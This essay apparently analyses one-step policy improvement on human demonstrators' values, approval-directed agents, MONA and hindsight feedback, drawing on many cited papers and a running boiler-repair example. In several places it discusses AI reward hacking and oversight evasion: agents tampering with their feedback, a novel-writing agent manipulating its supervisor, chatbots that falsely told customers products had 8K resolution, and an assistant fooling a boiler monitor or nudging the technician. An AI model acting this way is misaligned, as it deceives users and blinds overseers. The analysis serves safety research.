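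In *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, Cheng and Boots (2018) give an example in which AggreVaTe, which trains a learner on an expert's cost-to-go, makes the learner much worse. The learner makes two moves and must use the same number, x, for both. The first move puts the system at position 10x, and the cost is the squared distance between that position and the second move, (10x − x)² = 81x². The best choice is x = 0. But the expert always matches the second move to the position, so every first move has a cost-to-go of zero, and training gives the learner no reason to keep the first move small. It only learns to put its second move near the positions it has already seen. Starting from 1, x goes to 10, then 55, then 220, and the cost rises from 81 to almost 4 million. If the first move is multiplied by a number below 1 instead of by 10, the same training converges on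 the best choice. Cheng and Boots show that regularization can restore stability when the multiplier is above 1.

### A plan that needs five actions

Suppose a firm earns 100 for overhauling an old boiler, but only if someone makes all five visits. On the first visit, the firm can choose a quick patch instead, which earns a guaranteed 5. The technician starts the overhaul half the time, and then makes each further visit with probability 0.5. If she stops before the fifth visit, the firm earns nothing. There is no discounting.

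The fifth visit scores 100, because nothing remains to be done after it. The fourth scores 50, because the technician makes the fifth only half the time. Each earlier visit scores half as much as the one after it:

| Visit | Q^H of making it | Technician's average at that point | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 5.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
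| 5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The greedy assistant begins the overhaul because doing so scores 6.25 and the alternative scores 5. On every later visit the alternative is worth nothing, so the assistant continues, always finishes and earns 100. The advantages add up to 94.375, and adding the technician's average of 5.625 gives 100, consistent with the lemma. The assistant earns 16 times the 6.25 it scored on the first visit.

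If the overhaul takes six visits, the first one scores 3.125. The assistant then always chooses the patch, which scores 5, even though it would finish the overhaul if someone else made the first visit. If the technician never follows up, the first visit scores 0, however short the overhaul is. In general, the assistant begins a plan of n actions when 100 × pⁿ⁻¹ is more than 5, where p is the probability that the human takes each later action. For five actions, p must be above 47 percent, and for twenty actions above 85 percent. The same arithmetic applies to plans the firm would object to.

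This cutoff is sharp only for the greedy update. A softened assistant with a temperature of 2 would still begin the six-visit overhaul 28 percent of the time, because the technician sometimes begins it and the scores are close. Once it began the overhaul, it would nearly always finish, since the later scores are well above zero. Its average return would be about 30, six times that of the greedy assistant.

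Either of two changes to the method would make the greedy assistant begin an overhaul too. If it planned two visits of its own before assuming that the technician takes over, the first of the six visits would score 6.25 instead of 3.125. Or the firm could recompute the values for the improved policy. That policy finishes every overhaul under way, so the first visit would score 100.

If the technician never follows up, a five-visit overhaul takes five rounds of improvement with exact values, one for each visit. The first round teaches the assistant only to make the last visit, which yields 100 regardless of what the technician would do next. The second round adds the visit before it, and each later round adds the one before that.

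### Improving on random behavior

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, found that one step of improvement on a random policy often leads to good behavior in realistic tasks. They built complete maps of 155 environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 small grid worlds. Some had tens of millions of states. For each environment, they computed the exact values of a policy that picks every action with equal probability, then checked whether acting greedily on those values was optimal. It was optimal in 104 of the 155.

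They also ran PPO, a popular algorithm that alternates between acting and improving many times, for up to 5 million steps in each environment:

| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy on random-policy values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Greedy on random-policy values is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO mostly succeeded where one greedy step on the random policy's values was enough. A random policy plays badly, but it reaches a goal more often from a good position than from a bad one, and that difference lets the greedy step rank the actions.

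In the worst case, exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward. With A actions to choose from and T steps, there are A^T sequences, and an algorithm may have to try almost all of them. One greedy step would still be optimal if the action values were exact, since only the right first action has a value above zero. But that value is hard to estimate. With three actions and 50 steps, random play after the right first action finds the reward about once in 2 × 10²³ attempts. If there were also a safe alternative with a noticeable payoff, the wrong action would have the higher value even with exact estimates, as in the six-visit overhaul.

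Laidlaw and colleagues combine the two difficulties in a measure they call the *effective horizon*, k + log_A m. Here k is the number of steps the learner must search exhaustively before random play can take over, and m is the number of random rollouts it then needs from each point. A long delay before a reward does not in itself lengthen the effective horizon. If every correct action adds 1 to a reward that arrives only at the end, the random policy's values are the same as if each 1 arrived immediately. The effective horizon therefore stays short, even though the learner must account for rewards T steps away. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2.

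In these 155 environments, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so a solution is a fixed list of actions. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added chance by making each environment repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. In more than half of the altered environments, one greedy improvement step on the random policy's values got at least 95 percent of the way from the lowest possible return to the highest. In many of the others, the learner had to choose its own actions for two to five steps before the random policy took over.

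The same team then used neural networks to estimate these values from random play instead of computing them. The resulting algorithm succeeded in 85 percent of the environments where PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, both succeeded, and in none where both failed. This suggests that the many rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning often achieve little more than a few steps of improvement on random behavior would.

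Human demonstrators follow through on sensible plans more often than a random policy does, which raises the scores of the first actions. But they also never try some actions, and those actions have no outcomes to average. The 2023 experiments don't measure which effect is larger. The closest test, on 82 of the environments, started PPO from a policy that had already learned from human play or from a similar environment. The effective horizon, recomputed for that starting policy, accurately predicted how the amount of experience PPO needed would change.

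### Learning from a fixed set of records

The environments in these tests let the learner try anything. A firm with only its old records also has to worry about errors in its estimates, and for this case the important early comparison came from Brandfonbrener and colleagues in 2021. They used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded attempts at controlling simulated robots, on which random behavior scores about 0 and an expert about 100. To make the comparison fair, they held the form of the update fixed and varied only the number of rounds. Here is a selection of their scores:

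| Robot and source of the records | One round | Several rounds | Continual re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Walker, partly trained policy | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Half-cheetah, partly trained and expert policies | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Half-cheetah, random policy | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

One round of improvement usually worked as well as many rounds, or better, except on records of random behavior. The demonstrators were mostly computer programs, not people, but the values were still those of the policy that produced the records.

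More rounds can hurt because they need values for policies that nobody has run. Brandfonbrener and colleagues add a second reason, iterative error exploitation, which arises from using the same records in every round. Improvement favors actions whose values are overestimated by chance, and the next evaluation spreads the overestimates to the states that lead to those actions. In their example, a grid world has one good square and many bad ones with noisy rewards. When records are limited, a few bad squares look good by chance. The first round yields the best policy, and later rounds steer toward those squares.

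Greedy improvement on random values is often optimal, yet the result on random records was poor. Much of the difference probably lies in the update. Laidlaw and colleagues let the new policy take the action with the highest exact value, however far that moved it from the random policy. Offline methods keep the new policy close to the recorded behavior, and a policy that stays close to random behavior can't control a robot.

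*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares k rounds of the softened update with one, assuming that the records include enough visits to the states an optimal policy would reach. The paper proves that the advantage of k rounds is at least an amount that grows with k and with the improvement still available in each round, minus an error that shrinks as the records grow. When the recorded behavior is far from optimal and k is about as large as the number of steps in the task, the advantage grows with the length of the task.

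Their typical case is a task in which parts of bad attempts can be combined into a good solution. In navigation, one failed trip may contain the first half of the right route, and another the second half. The value of setting out on the first half is low under the recorded behavior, because the travelers who did so usually got lost later. One round corrects the later decisions, but a further round is needed before the value of setting out reflects that correction. The six-visit overhaul has the same problem, with abandoned visits instead of navigation errors. In tests on 10-by-10 grid worlds, several rounds did better than one when Kumar and colleagues mixed random behavior into the records. With purely expert records, plain imitation did best.

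Choi and colleagues gave an example of policies that only a chain of short moves can reach, and they also tested whether dividing one large policy movement into several small ones helps in practice. They trained chains of up to four policies, each of which raises the estimated value while staying close to the policy before it. On nine D4RL tasks, a chain of four and a single policy scored about the same, 69.1 and 66.6, when the total movement allowed was small. At intermediate settings, the chain scored 79.9 and the single policy fell to 41.9. Extending the total movement also helped. At one small step size, adding a second policy raised the average score from 62.6 to 67.9.

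The gains don't show that keeping each policy close to the previous one in the chain is what helps, since a control that kept the later policies close to the first one scored 0.73 points higher on average. In other experiments, the scores of longer chains collapsed on some expert datasets where a single policy did well. The results also don't measure how much a policy improves when it is trained on a demonstrator's values, Q^H. In the main experiments, the value network estimated the values of the first policy in the chain, which kept changing during training. The other experiments used IQL, which estimates how well the best recorded actions would do. The study is therefore evidence about how to update a policy given a set of values.

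### Larger data sets and real robots

On a long task, even one round of improvement may fail because its values are hard to learn. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested four standard methods on four simulated robot tasks. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each task, a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks were moving a set of cubes, two versions of a button puzzle, and walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze. None of the methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. A much larger network, with 591 million parameters, did not fix this.

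Park and colleagues attribute much of the problem to errors that build up when a method estimates each value from the next one, as SARSA and Q-learning do. They tested this on a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 states, where every wrong action sends the learner back to the start. Estimating values across 64 steps at a time gave much smaller errors than estimating them one step at a time, and it kept working on longer locks.

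Their own method, SHARSA, chooses a subgoal several steps ahead instead of a single action. One model, trained to imitate the records, proposes subgoals. A value network trained with SARSA scores them, and a second imitation model carries out the movements toward the best one. The values are those of the scripts that produced the records. These scripts moved cubes, pressed buttons and wandered through the maze at random. So SHARSA does a single round of improvement on its demonstrator, which is a program. A variant called double SHARSA also uses the scripts' values to choose the individual movements. SHARSA, counting this variant, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though none mastered them all.

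One round of improvement was not enough by itself. Contrastive reinforcement learning, one of the four standard methods, is also a one-step method, and it did comparatively well in the maze but made no progress with the cubes. Choosing subgoals helps because the longer the stretch that the learner commits to, the less its choice depends on the demonstrator's follow-through. In the overhaul example, if the assistant decides on two visits at a time, the first pair of a six-visit overhaul scores 6.25, because the technician's unreliability matters only from the third visit on.

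SHARSA assumes the recorded behavior is nearly optimal within each short stretch, and double SHARSA relaxes this assumption somewhat. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the more basic concern that shortening the horizon can remove information that no later processing recovers. For example, if the firm cut its records into separate pieces of three visits, a piece from the start of an overhaul would not show that the sixth visit pays 100. The paper presents this as a complement to the finding that shorter horizons help with scaling, since it identifies the cases in which no algorithm can make shortening the horizon safe.

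The robot from Physical Intelligence comes closest to large-scale one-step improvement on human behavior. Its tasks take 5 to 15 minutes, and its reward is −1 for every time step plus a large penalty for failure, so the values reflect both speed and reliability. The first phase of training uses only human demonstrations. Amin and colleagues then fine-tuned the robot on further demonstrations of each task, and it performed better than a model that had learned by imitation alone before the same fine-tuning. Using the human demonstrators' values therefore helped even before the robot had practiced anything itself.

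The largest gains came afterwards, when the robot practiced and the developers refitted the value network to include its attempts. This more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on the hardest laundry and espresso tasks and cut failures by more than half. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Amin and colleagues note that a single cycle of practice and retraining was often enough for a significant improvement. But the first phase had already improved the policy once, using values estimated from human data, so this cycle was a second improvement step, and its values also reflected the robot's own attempts.

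## Immediate human approval and measured outcomes

Estimating Q^H requires records of outcomes. A firm without such records could ask the technician to rate each decision as the assistant makes it, before anyone knows whether the boiler will last the month. *Approval* here means a rating that an overseer gives an action without seeing its outcome. An assistant can learn from approval much as it learns from Q^H, by favoring the highest-scoring action in each state.

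### Acting on a predicted rating

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the *approval-directed agent* in 2014. In his description, a machine called Arthur estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good, even if it could find better ones, so it plays only as well as the weaker of the two.

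Christiano accepted this limit because he expected such an agent to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does superficial work, and Hugh will probably notice. By contrast, a machine that pursues a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who could fix it.

The sizes of the ratings matter as well as their order. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead rate a detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because it wastes only a few minutes, and still 1 when the bridge is unsound, the detour has an expected rating of just over 0.995,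 so Arthur takes it.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) formally defines approval as the overseer's feedback δ(s, a) on action a in state s, where δ(s, a₁) > δ(s, a₂) whenever the overseer prefers a₁ to a₂ in that state. An approval-optimal policy has the highest expected δ in every state. The definition fixes only the order of the ratings. This is enough for an agent that has learned the ratings exactly, but not for an uncertain one, whose best choice can also depend on how much the ratings differ.

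Approval usually includes a forecast. Christiano advises Hugh to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences, and Uesato and colleagues likewise say that approval, unlike an ordinary reward, accounts for long-term consequences. The agent should therefore maximize each rating separately, with a discount factor of zero, because adding the ratings would count the same consequences more than once. Suppose the technician rates the boiler decisions by her own Q^H. She gives 2 to opening the pump and then 9 to fitting a new seal, for a total of 11, which is more than the 7 she gives a leak test. But the 2 already includes the value of a working boiler, so the total overstates the plan's value, which is 8.

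### What trainers' feedback measures

Researchers who let ordinary people train robots had to work out what a trainer's praise refers to. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches the agent and gives it positive or negative numbers. The system learns to predict these numbers for each state and action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, note that because TAMER maximizes only the next number, its feedback can be read as samples of Q*. When systems instead treated feedback as an ordinary reward to accumulate, agents often found loops in which they could collect praise repeatedly.

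TAMER assumes that a trainer judges an action the same way however the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with online participants who trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. For two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the last round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On average, participants rated the first step of that route positively only when it improved on their dog's earlier behavior. It got 9.8 from those who had been training a bad dog, −18.3 from those with an alright dog and −10.8 from those with a good one. Only the bad dog's ratings differed reliably from the others.

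Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as an advantage over the learner's current policy, whereas A^H is an advantage over the human's. On the pressure problem, an assistant that always opened the pump and put the old seal back would achieve −1 + 1 = 0, so a refill, worth 4, would earn +4. Once the assistant ran the leak test every time, a refill would earn −3. This definition also explains why trainers stop praising a learner that always takes a good action, since that action's advantage is then zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes the same decline in redundant praise as a learner settles into correct behavior.

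COACH is close to one-step improvement only at the start, while the assistant still imitates the technician and its advantages are A^H. If the firm collected feedback only then, the assistant would improve once on A^H. But in COACH, the trainer keeps giving feedback on the improved learner, and the process converges to a local optimum, as repeated rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning can.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that when people compare two short clips of behavior, their preferences usually reflect *regret*, which is how far each clip falls short of the best possible behavior. In their example, two clips of an agent heading for a goal have the same reward, a time penalty of 2, but the agent follows the best route in the first and moves to a worse position in the second. Most people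 would probably prefer the first clip. A model fit to such preferences learns the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

The highest optimal advantage in every state is zero, so an agent that adds up these scores can never gain by planning for a better score later, and any discount leads to the same best behavior. Knox and colleagues think this helps explain why developers of ChatGPT and similar systems can fit a model to human comparisons of replies and then train the chatbot on each reply separately, although a conversation has many turns. Ignoring the later turns would need a justification if the learned scores were ordinary rewards, but not if they are advantages, which already take later turns into account.

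But the optimal advantage is defined for an agent that acts perfectly from then on, and raters may not expect that. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a short route beside a cliff and a longer, safe one. If the trained agent would drive off the cliff, a rater should prefer the longer route, even though a perfect driver would take the short one. This resembles the learner on the narrow ledge in Ross and Bagnell's work. In a human study, raters' beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could influence those beliefs. In simulations, it was often a mistake for raters to assume that the agent would act perfectly.

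The boiler example shows how much the assumption matters. These are the advantages of each action on the pressure problem, depending on whom the rater expects to act next:

| Expected continuation | Refill | Leak test | Open the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technician | −0.7 | +2.3 | −2.7 |
| The assistant after one greedy improvement | −3 | 0 | +1 |
| The best possible policy | −4 | −1 | 0 |

A rater will discourage opening the pump if they expect the technician to finish the job, and encourage it if they expect a competent assistant to finish it.

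### When approval equals Q^H

The technician's approval matches the one-step score when she forecasts correctly, assumes that she will carry on herself after the rated action, and cares only about the recorded reward. She then rates opening the pump at 2, which is also its value under Q^H.

Farquhar and colleagues build this case into MONA, their method of training on approval. Each action earns an immediate reward, r^I, plus an approval reward, r^A, for its expected usefulness later. They set the approval to the expected value of the next state when an expert with policy H carries on:

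r^A(s, a) = E[V^H(s′)]

The agent then maximizes r^I + r^A, which is Q^H. By the policy improvement theorem, it achieves at least the expert's expected return from every state. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe MONA as one-step improvement on the expert and imitation as "0-step" improvement. They also prove that if the approval reflects the best possible continuation, the agent becomes optimal, as in Ngo's comparison.

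The proof does not depend on where the approval comes from. The guarantee on the recorded reward would be the same whether the technician forecast the value of having the pump open or the firm calculated it from her old records. But the safety case for MONA requires a person to have judged the action in advance.

To forecast correctly, the technician has to know her own habits, including that she puts the old seal back three times out of four. If she believes she always fits a new one, she will rate opening the pump at 8. Q^H does not have this error because it is based on records of what she did.

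### What each kind of score misses

In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its move 37 looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Ngo similarly argued in 2020 that training AlphaGo took only a rule for who had won, whereas training it on approval would have required a supervisor who understood the advantages of each move. He thought this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

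Measured outcomes can reveal a good move that nobody foresaw. However, values fitted to human games provide little information about moves that people rarely play. Rollouts would test such a move directly, but under Q^H a human plays on from the new position, so the move scores well only if the human can exploit it. A human demonstrator's records can also reveal smaller effects that the demonstrator did not expect. For example, the technician may think that cleaning a filter makes no difference, while her records show that the boilers last longer when she does it.

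People also approve of actions that turn out badly. Suppose the assistant proposes pouring a sealant into the pipes. The technician thinks it is harmless and approves, but it blocks the pump within two weeks. The check after a month would show the damage. If the pump took two months to block, the check would miss the damage, and only a rater who knew about sealants could prevent it. Ngo gave the examples of a speech and a startup idea, which one can judge better after hearing the audience's reaction or seeing someone try the idea.

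Raters can object to an action for reasons other than its results. Under Uesato and colleagues' definition, the overseer's preference can have any basis, so she can mark the assistant down for lying to a customer even if the lie does no harm and the boiler runs. Shah gave the example of a boat-racing program that learned to go around in circles instead of finishing the race because its automated reward function rewarded circling. A person rating each move would not have approved. Q^H leaves out this kind of objection, but the human continuation gives some protection in the boat race. A turn toward the circle would earn credit only for the points the boat collected before a human player took over and went back to racing.

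The weakness of approval is that an agent can raise its rating by changing what the rater believes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to make a human think an action will lead to desirable outcomes. They suggest that the agent could explain its reasons before the overseer rates an action, but warn that this would make it easier for the agent to get approval for a bad action.

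An agent might also interfere with the rating, for example by pressing a button that adds points. Christiano explained how an approval-directed agent could avoid this. Suppose action X raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. An agent that sees only the rating of the action it took will prefer X, because taking X earns a rating 0.1 higher than taking Y. If Hugh also rates actions that the agent didn't take, Y gets a higher rating than X whether or not the agent took X.

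Uesato and colleagues' *decoupled approval* turns this into a training algorithm. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and training changes the probability only of the action it asked about. If interference adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the agent asks about, that amount cancels out on average. In simulated 3D environments, standard algorithms learned to tamper with their feedback, while the decoupled agents did not and still did the task well. The protection fails if the interference depends on which action the agent asks about. In Christiano's example, the overseer, Hugh, rates hacking highly once he has been hacked, so an agent that thinks he has probably been hacked already would choose to hack him.

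### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways for an overseer to arrive at a rating, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer rates an action | Who finishes the task | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the task herself | The overseer | Her forecast | Blocks any plan that she could not complete |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | The agent | Her forecast | Blocks any plan whose value she cannot see |
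| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The overseer or the agent | The predictor's forecast | The predictor may see a trick and not mention it |
| Finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality | The overseer | Observed results | She may complete a trick without realizing it |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent | Simulated results | Similar incentives to ordinary reinforcement learning |
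| Plays out the whole task in reality and assigns credit backwards | The agent | Real results | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that the overseer will often do best to predict an action's usefulness assuming that the agent will carry on, because people can evaluate many plans that they could not devise or carry out themselves. Most of their experiments used this kind of approval. They illustrate a trick that a stronger predictor might not mention with a task in which an agent summarizes a loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan. Traders in a prediction market might notice that the summary contains a hidden clue to the nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

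Estimating Q^H from fresh rollouts corresponds to having the overseer finish the task herself. The safest construction uses the same formula, but with her prediction of how she would finish instead of a measured outcome. With measured outcomes, an action can score well even if it works for reasons she doesn't understand. Some of these actions may be good repairs, and others may set up a trick that she then completes, as happened in the paper's loan experiment.

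The list leaves out values fitted to old logs. Estimation errors aside, values fitted to the technician's old records can't reward a new way of nudging her, so for tricks of this kind they are closer to the safe end of the list than rollouts are.

### Ngo and Shah on errors in approval

Ngo doubted that the safer constructions would stay safe with a capable agent. The supervisor can train an agent to do difficult things only if her ratings reflect which actions lead to good results, so she has to predict those results. Ngo thought these predictions would bring back the incentives that approval was meant to remove.

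His example is an agent trained to write bestselling novels. Its developers let it write only one paragraph at a time, hoping that a single paragraph is too short to manipulate anyone. The agent plans a novel containing pro-AI propaganda and submits the first paragraph. To judge the paragraph, the supervisor predicts the ones that would follow, so she reads a prediction of the propaganda. This influences her to rate the opening slightly higher, and training reinforces planning to manipulate the supervisor.

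The supervisor might predict only that propaganda is coming, without working out what it says. Ngo answered that she would still have to know whether it would help the book sell, which requires examining it closely. If she can't predict in that much detail, she can't reward plans that depend on it. An agent building a rocket may have to make particular nuts and bolts months before they are needed, and a supervisor who doesn't foresee their use has no reason to approve of them. Ngo allowed that manipulation might need more precise predictions than useful work does, which would leave room for a safe supervisor. He thought the opposite more likely, since building a rocket depends more on exact details than persuasion does.

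In the example of the novel, the supervisor expects the agent to write the rest. If she instead rated the opening by how she would continue the book herself, she would imagine her own paragraphs, and the agent's propaganda would not influence her. Q^H also assumes a human continuation, so the agent's opening would get a high score only if the human author tended to turn such openings into bestsellers. One-step improvement avoids this form of manipulation, but it also gives up some novels that only the agent could finish.

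Shah agreed that supervisors have to predict consequences, and that perfect approval would be no better than a perfect reward. But he argued that small errors in a reward can give an agent a reason to cause a catastrophe, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. Most simple rewards favor gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, whereas approval favors these actions only if the overseer thinks they are the right thing to do.

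Ngo asked Shah to imagine a supervisor who approves of an action to the extent that she expects it to produce more berries. Ngo argued that this agent would learn to acquire power, as would an agent rewarded for berries, because power leads to berries. Shah replied that the supervisor would disapprove when she saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo said that she could also give a low reward at that point. Shah accepted this, but thought that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

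Turner, who took Shah's side, compared two agents meant to give him a fun day. He argued that an agent maximizing an imperfectly defined reward for his having a fun day would take over the world and leave him with little fun. The other agent would maximize his approval of each action, based on whether he thought the action would lead to a fun adventure. He thought catastrophe would be harder to reach this way, because many separate judgments of actions, which he called "quasi-independently predicted", would have to combine into a dangerous policy. He thought this possible but was not convinced it would happen.

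Ngo denied that the judgments were independent, because each was about whether an action would lead to a fun adventure. If the rater is wrong about what leads to one, the same mistake affects every judgment. Turner's point is strongest when the rater's errors come from inattention or chance, and much weaker when the agent can exploit a single false belief of the rater's at every step. Turner later said that he had been thinking about agents that reason short-sightedly, while Ngo had been discussing how developers train them.

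Demski said in the same discussion that random errors in a trusted overseer's answers might do little harm if they were independent of one another, but that a mistake many later judgments build on would be dangerous in the same way as a mistake in an ordinary reward.

One-step improvement lies between these cases. Suppose the firm wrongly records a reward of 100 for a five-step trick, and the technician would complete the trick no more reliably than the five-visit overhaul. The error then adds only 6.25 to the first step's score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that has learned to finish the trick credits the first step with the full 100. If an overseer wrongly approved of only the last step, the first step would gain nothing. Under Q^H, an error in the recorded reward therefore spreads to earlier actions, but it shrinks with every step that the human might not take.

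Ngo and Shah concluded that they disagreed mainly about whether people can approve of actions without estimating how good the consequences are. Shah thought that people mostly act on habits and heuristics, and predict consequences only in unfamiliar situations. His example was that most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, and he doubted that they reach this judgment by comparing outcomes. He also hoped for overseers more capable than the agent, such as a human judge with AI help. Ngo thought that judgments about novel strategies would have to rest on results, and that a supervisor might as well look at the actual results. Q^H uses actual results, and it leaves out the approval based on habit and principle that Shah was relying on.

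### Showing raters simulated outcomes

Raters' foresight also failed in experiments with current language models. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers and found that training on immediate ratings made the chatbots mislead the customers. As a remedy, they showed raters a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

In the main experiment, a chatbot helped a customer choose among three products. The chatbot could see a table of their features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one of the products or nothing. In one case, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product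 scored 1.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two chatbot services was better. In one condition the judge rated the services straight after the purchase decision. In the other, the judge first learned more about the outcome, such as whether the television was really 8K. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training. These are the results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, which they trained with PPO. Both measures run from −1 to 1:

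| Feedback in training | Average rating | True benefit to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the large model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned almost perfect ratings while customers bought products that didn't meet their needs. It told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models had 8K, while the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that none did. Immediate ratings also rose while users' benefit fell in tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice.

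Liang and colleagues explain the result by what the chatbot can influence. A rater who has to predict how a purchase will turn out relies on what the chatbot has said, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. The simulator works out the purchase's outcome without access to the conversation, so the chatbot can't raise its rating by distorting the simulator's errors. This explains why even the small model was useful as a simulator.

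They then tested finished chatbots on 200 people, each of whom used either a chatbot trained on immediate feedback or one trained with hindsight. The participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep the product or return it:

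| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome, but there was a large difference afterwards. The participants only evaluated the chatbots, and the training feedback came from the simulated judge. The study therefore shows that hindsight produced better chatbots, but not how much real raters' forecasts would have misled the training.

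The design is similar to estimating Q^H from rollouts. The chatbot acts, a model of a human makes the decision that follows, and the outcome determines the score. The shop suits the method unusually well because the relevant result is known right after the purchase, the measure of success is nearly the same as what the customer wants, and the chatbot cannot change the record of whether a television is 8K.

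Farquhar and colleagues respond that telling customers what they want to hear is *single-step* reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward, and that MONA does not claim to prevent this. They are concerned with multi-step plans that exploit a fault in the outcome measure, which rating by hindsight can reward. For future systems much more capable than people, they recommend rating actions by foresight and using other methods to help overseers recognize misleading answers. The shop experiment doesn't test this advice, because its outcome measure had no comparable fault for a longer plan to exploit. It does show that an overseer who rates by foresight needs such help even when the agent is a small language model.

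## Incentives that remain and incentives that disappear

When an exploit takes several actions, the score for the early ones depends on who the scoring method assumes will take the later ones.

### Four actions scored in three ways

Suppose the heating firm puts a monitor in every boiler and bases the recorded reward on the monitor's reports. On one visit, the assistant chooses among four actions, and the technician handles whatever happens next. Each outcome also has a *wanted value*, the reward the firm would give if it knew everything that had happened.

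A plain repair is worth 5 on both measures, and the technician forecasts 5. A skilled repair is worth 8 on both, but she doesn't trust it and forecasts 3.

In the *setup*, the assistant takes the cover off the monitor and exposes two contacts. Bridging them makes the monitor report a perfect boiler from then on. This records 20 but has a wanted value of −10, because the boiler can then fail unnoticed. The technician would bridge the contacts 2 percent of the time. Otherwise she puts the cover back, and the visit is worth 1. Her forecast is 1.

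In the *nudge*, the assistant adds a routine-looking wiring instruction to the job sheet. The technician follows it 60 percent of the time, without realizing that it makes the monitor overstate the boiler's condition. When she does, the recorded value is 15 and the wanted value is again −10. Otherwise the visit is worth 1. Her forecast is 4.

Under Q^H, the setup scores 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.38, and the nudge scores 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 1 = 9.4.

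| Action | Technician's forecast | Q^H | Q* | Wanted value if the technician carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repair | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Skilled repair | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Setup | 1 | 1.38 | 20 | 0.78 |
| Nudge | 4 | 9.4 | 15 | −5.6 |

An assistant that follows the technician's approval makes the plain repair. One that follows Q* takes the cover off and then bridges the contacts itself. One that follows Q^H writes the misleading instruction. If that instruction were not available, the assistant following Q^H would make the skilled repair, the best of the four options, which the assistant following approval misses.

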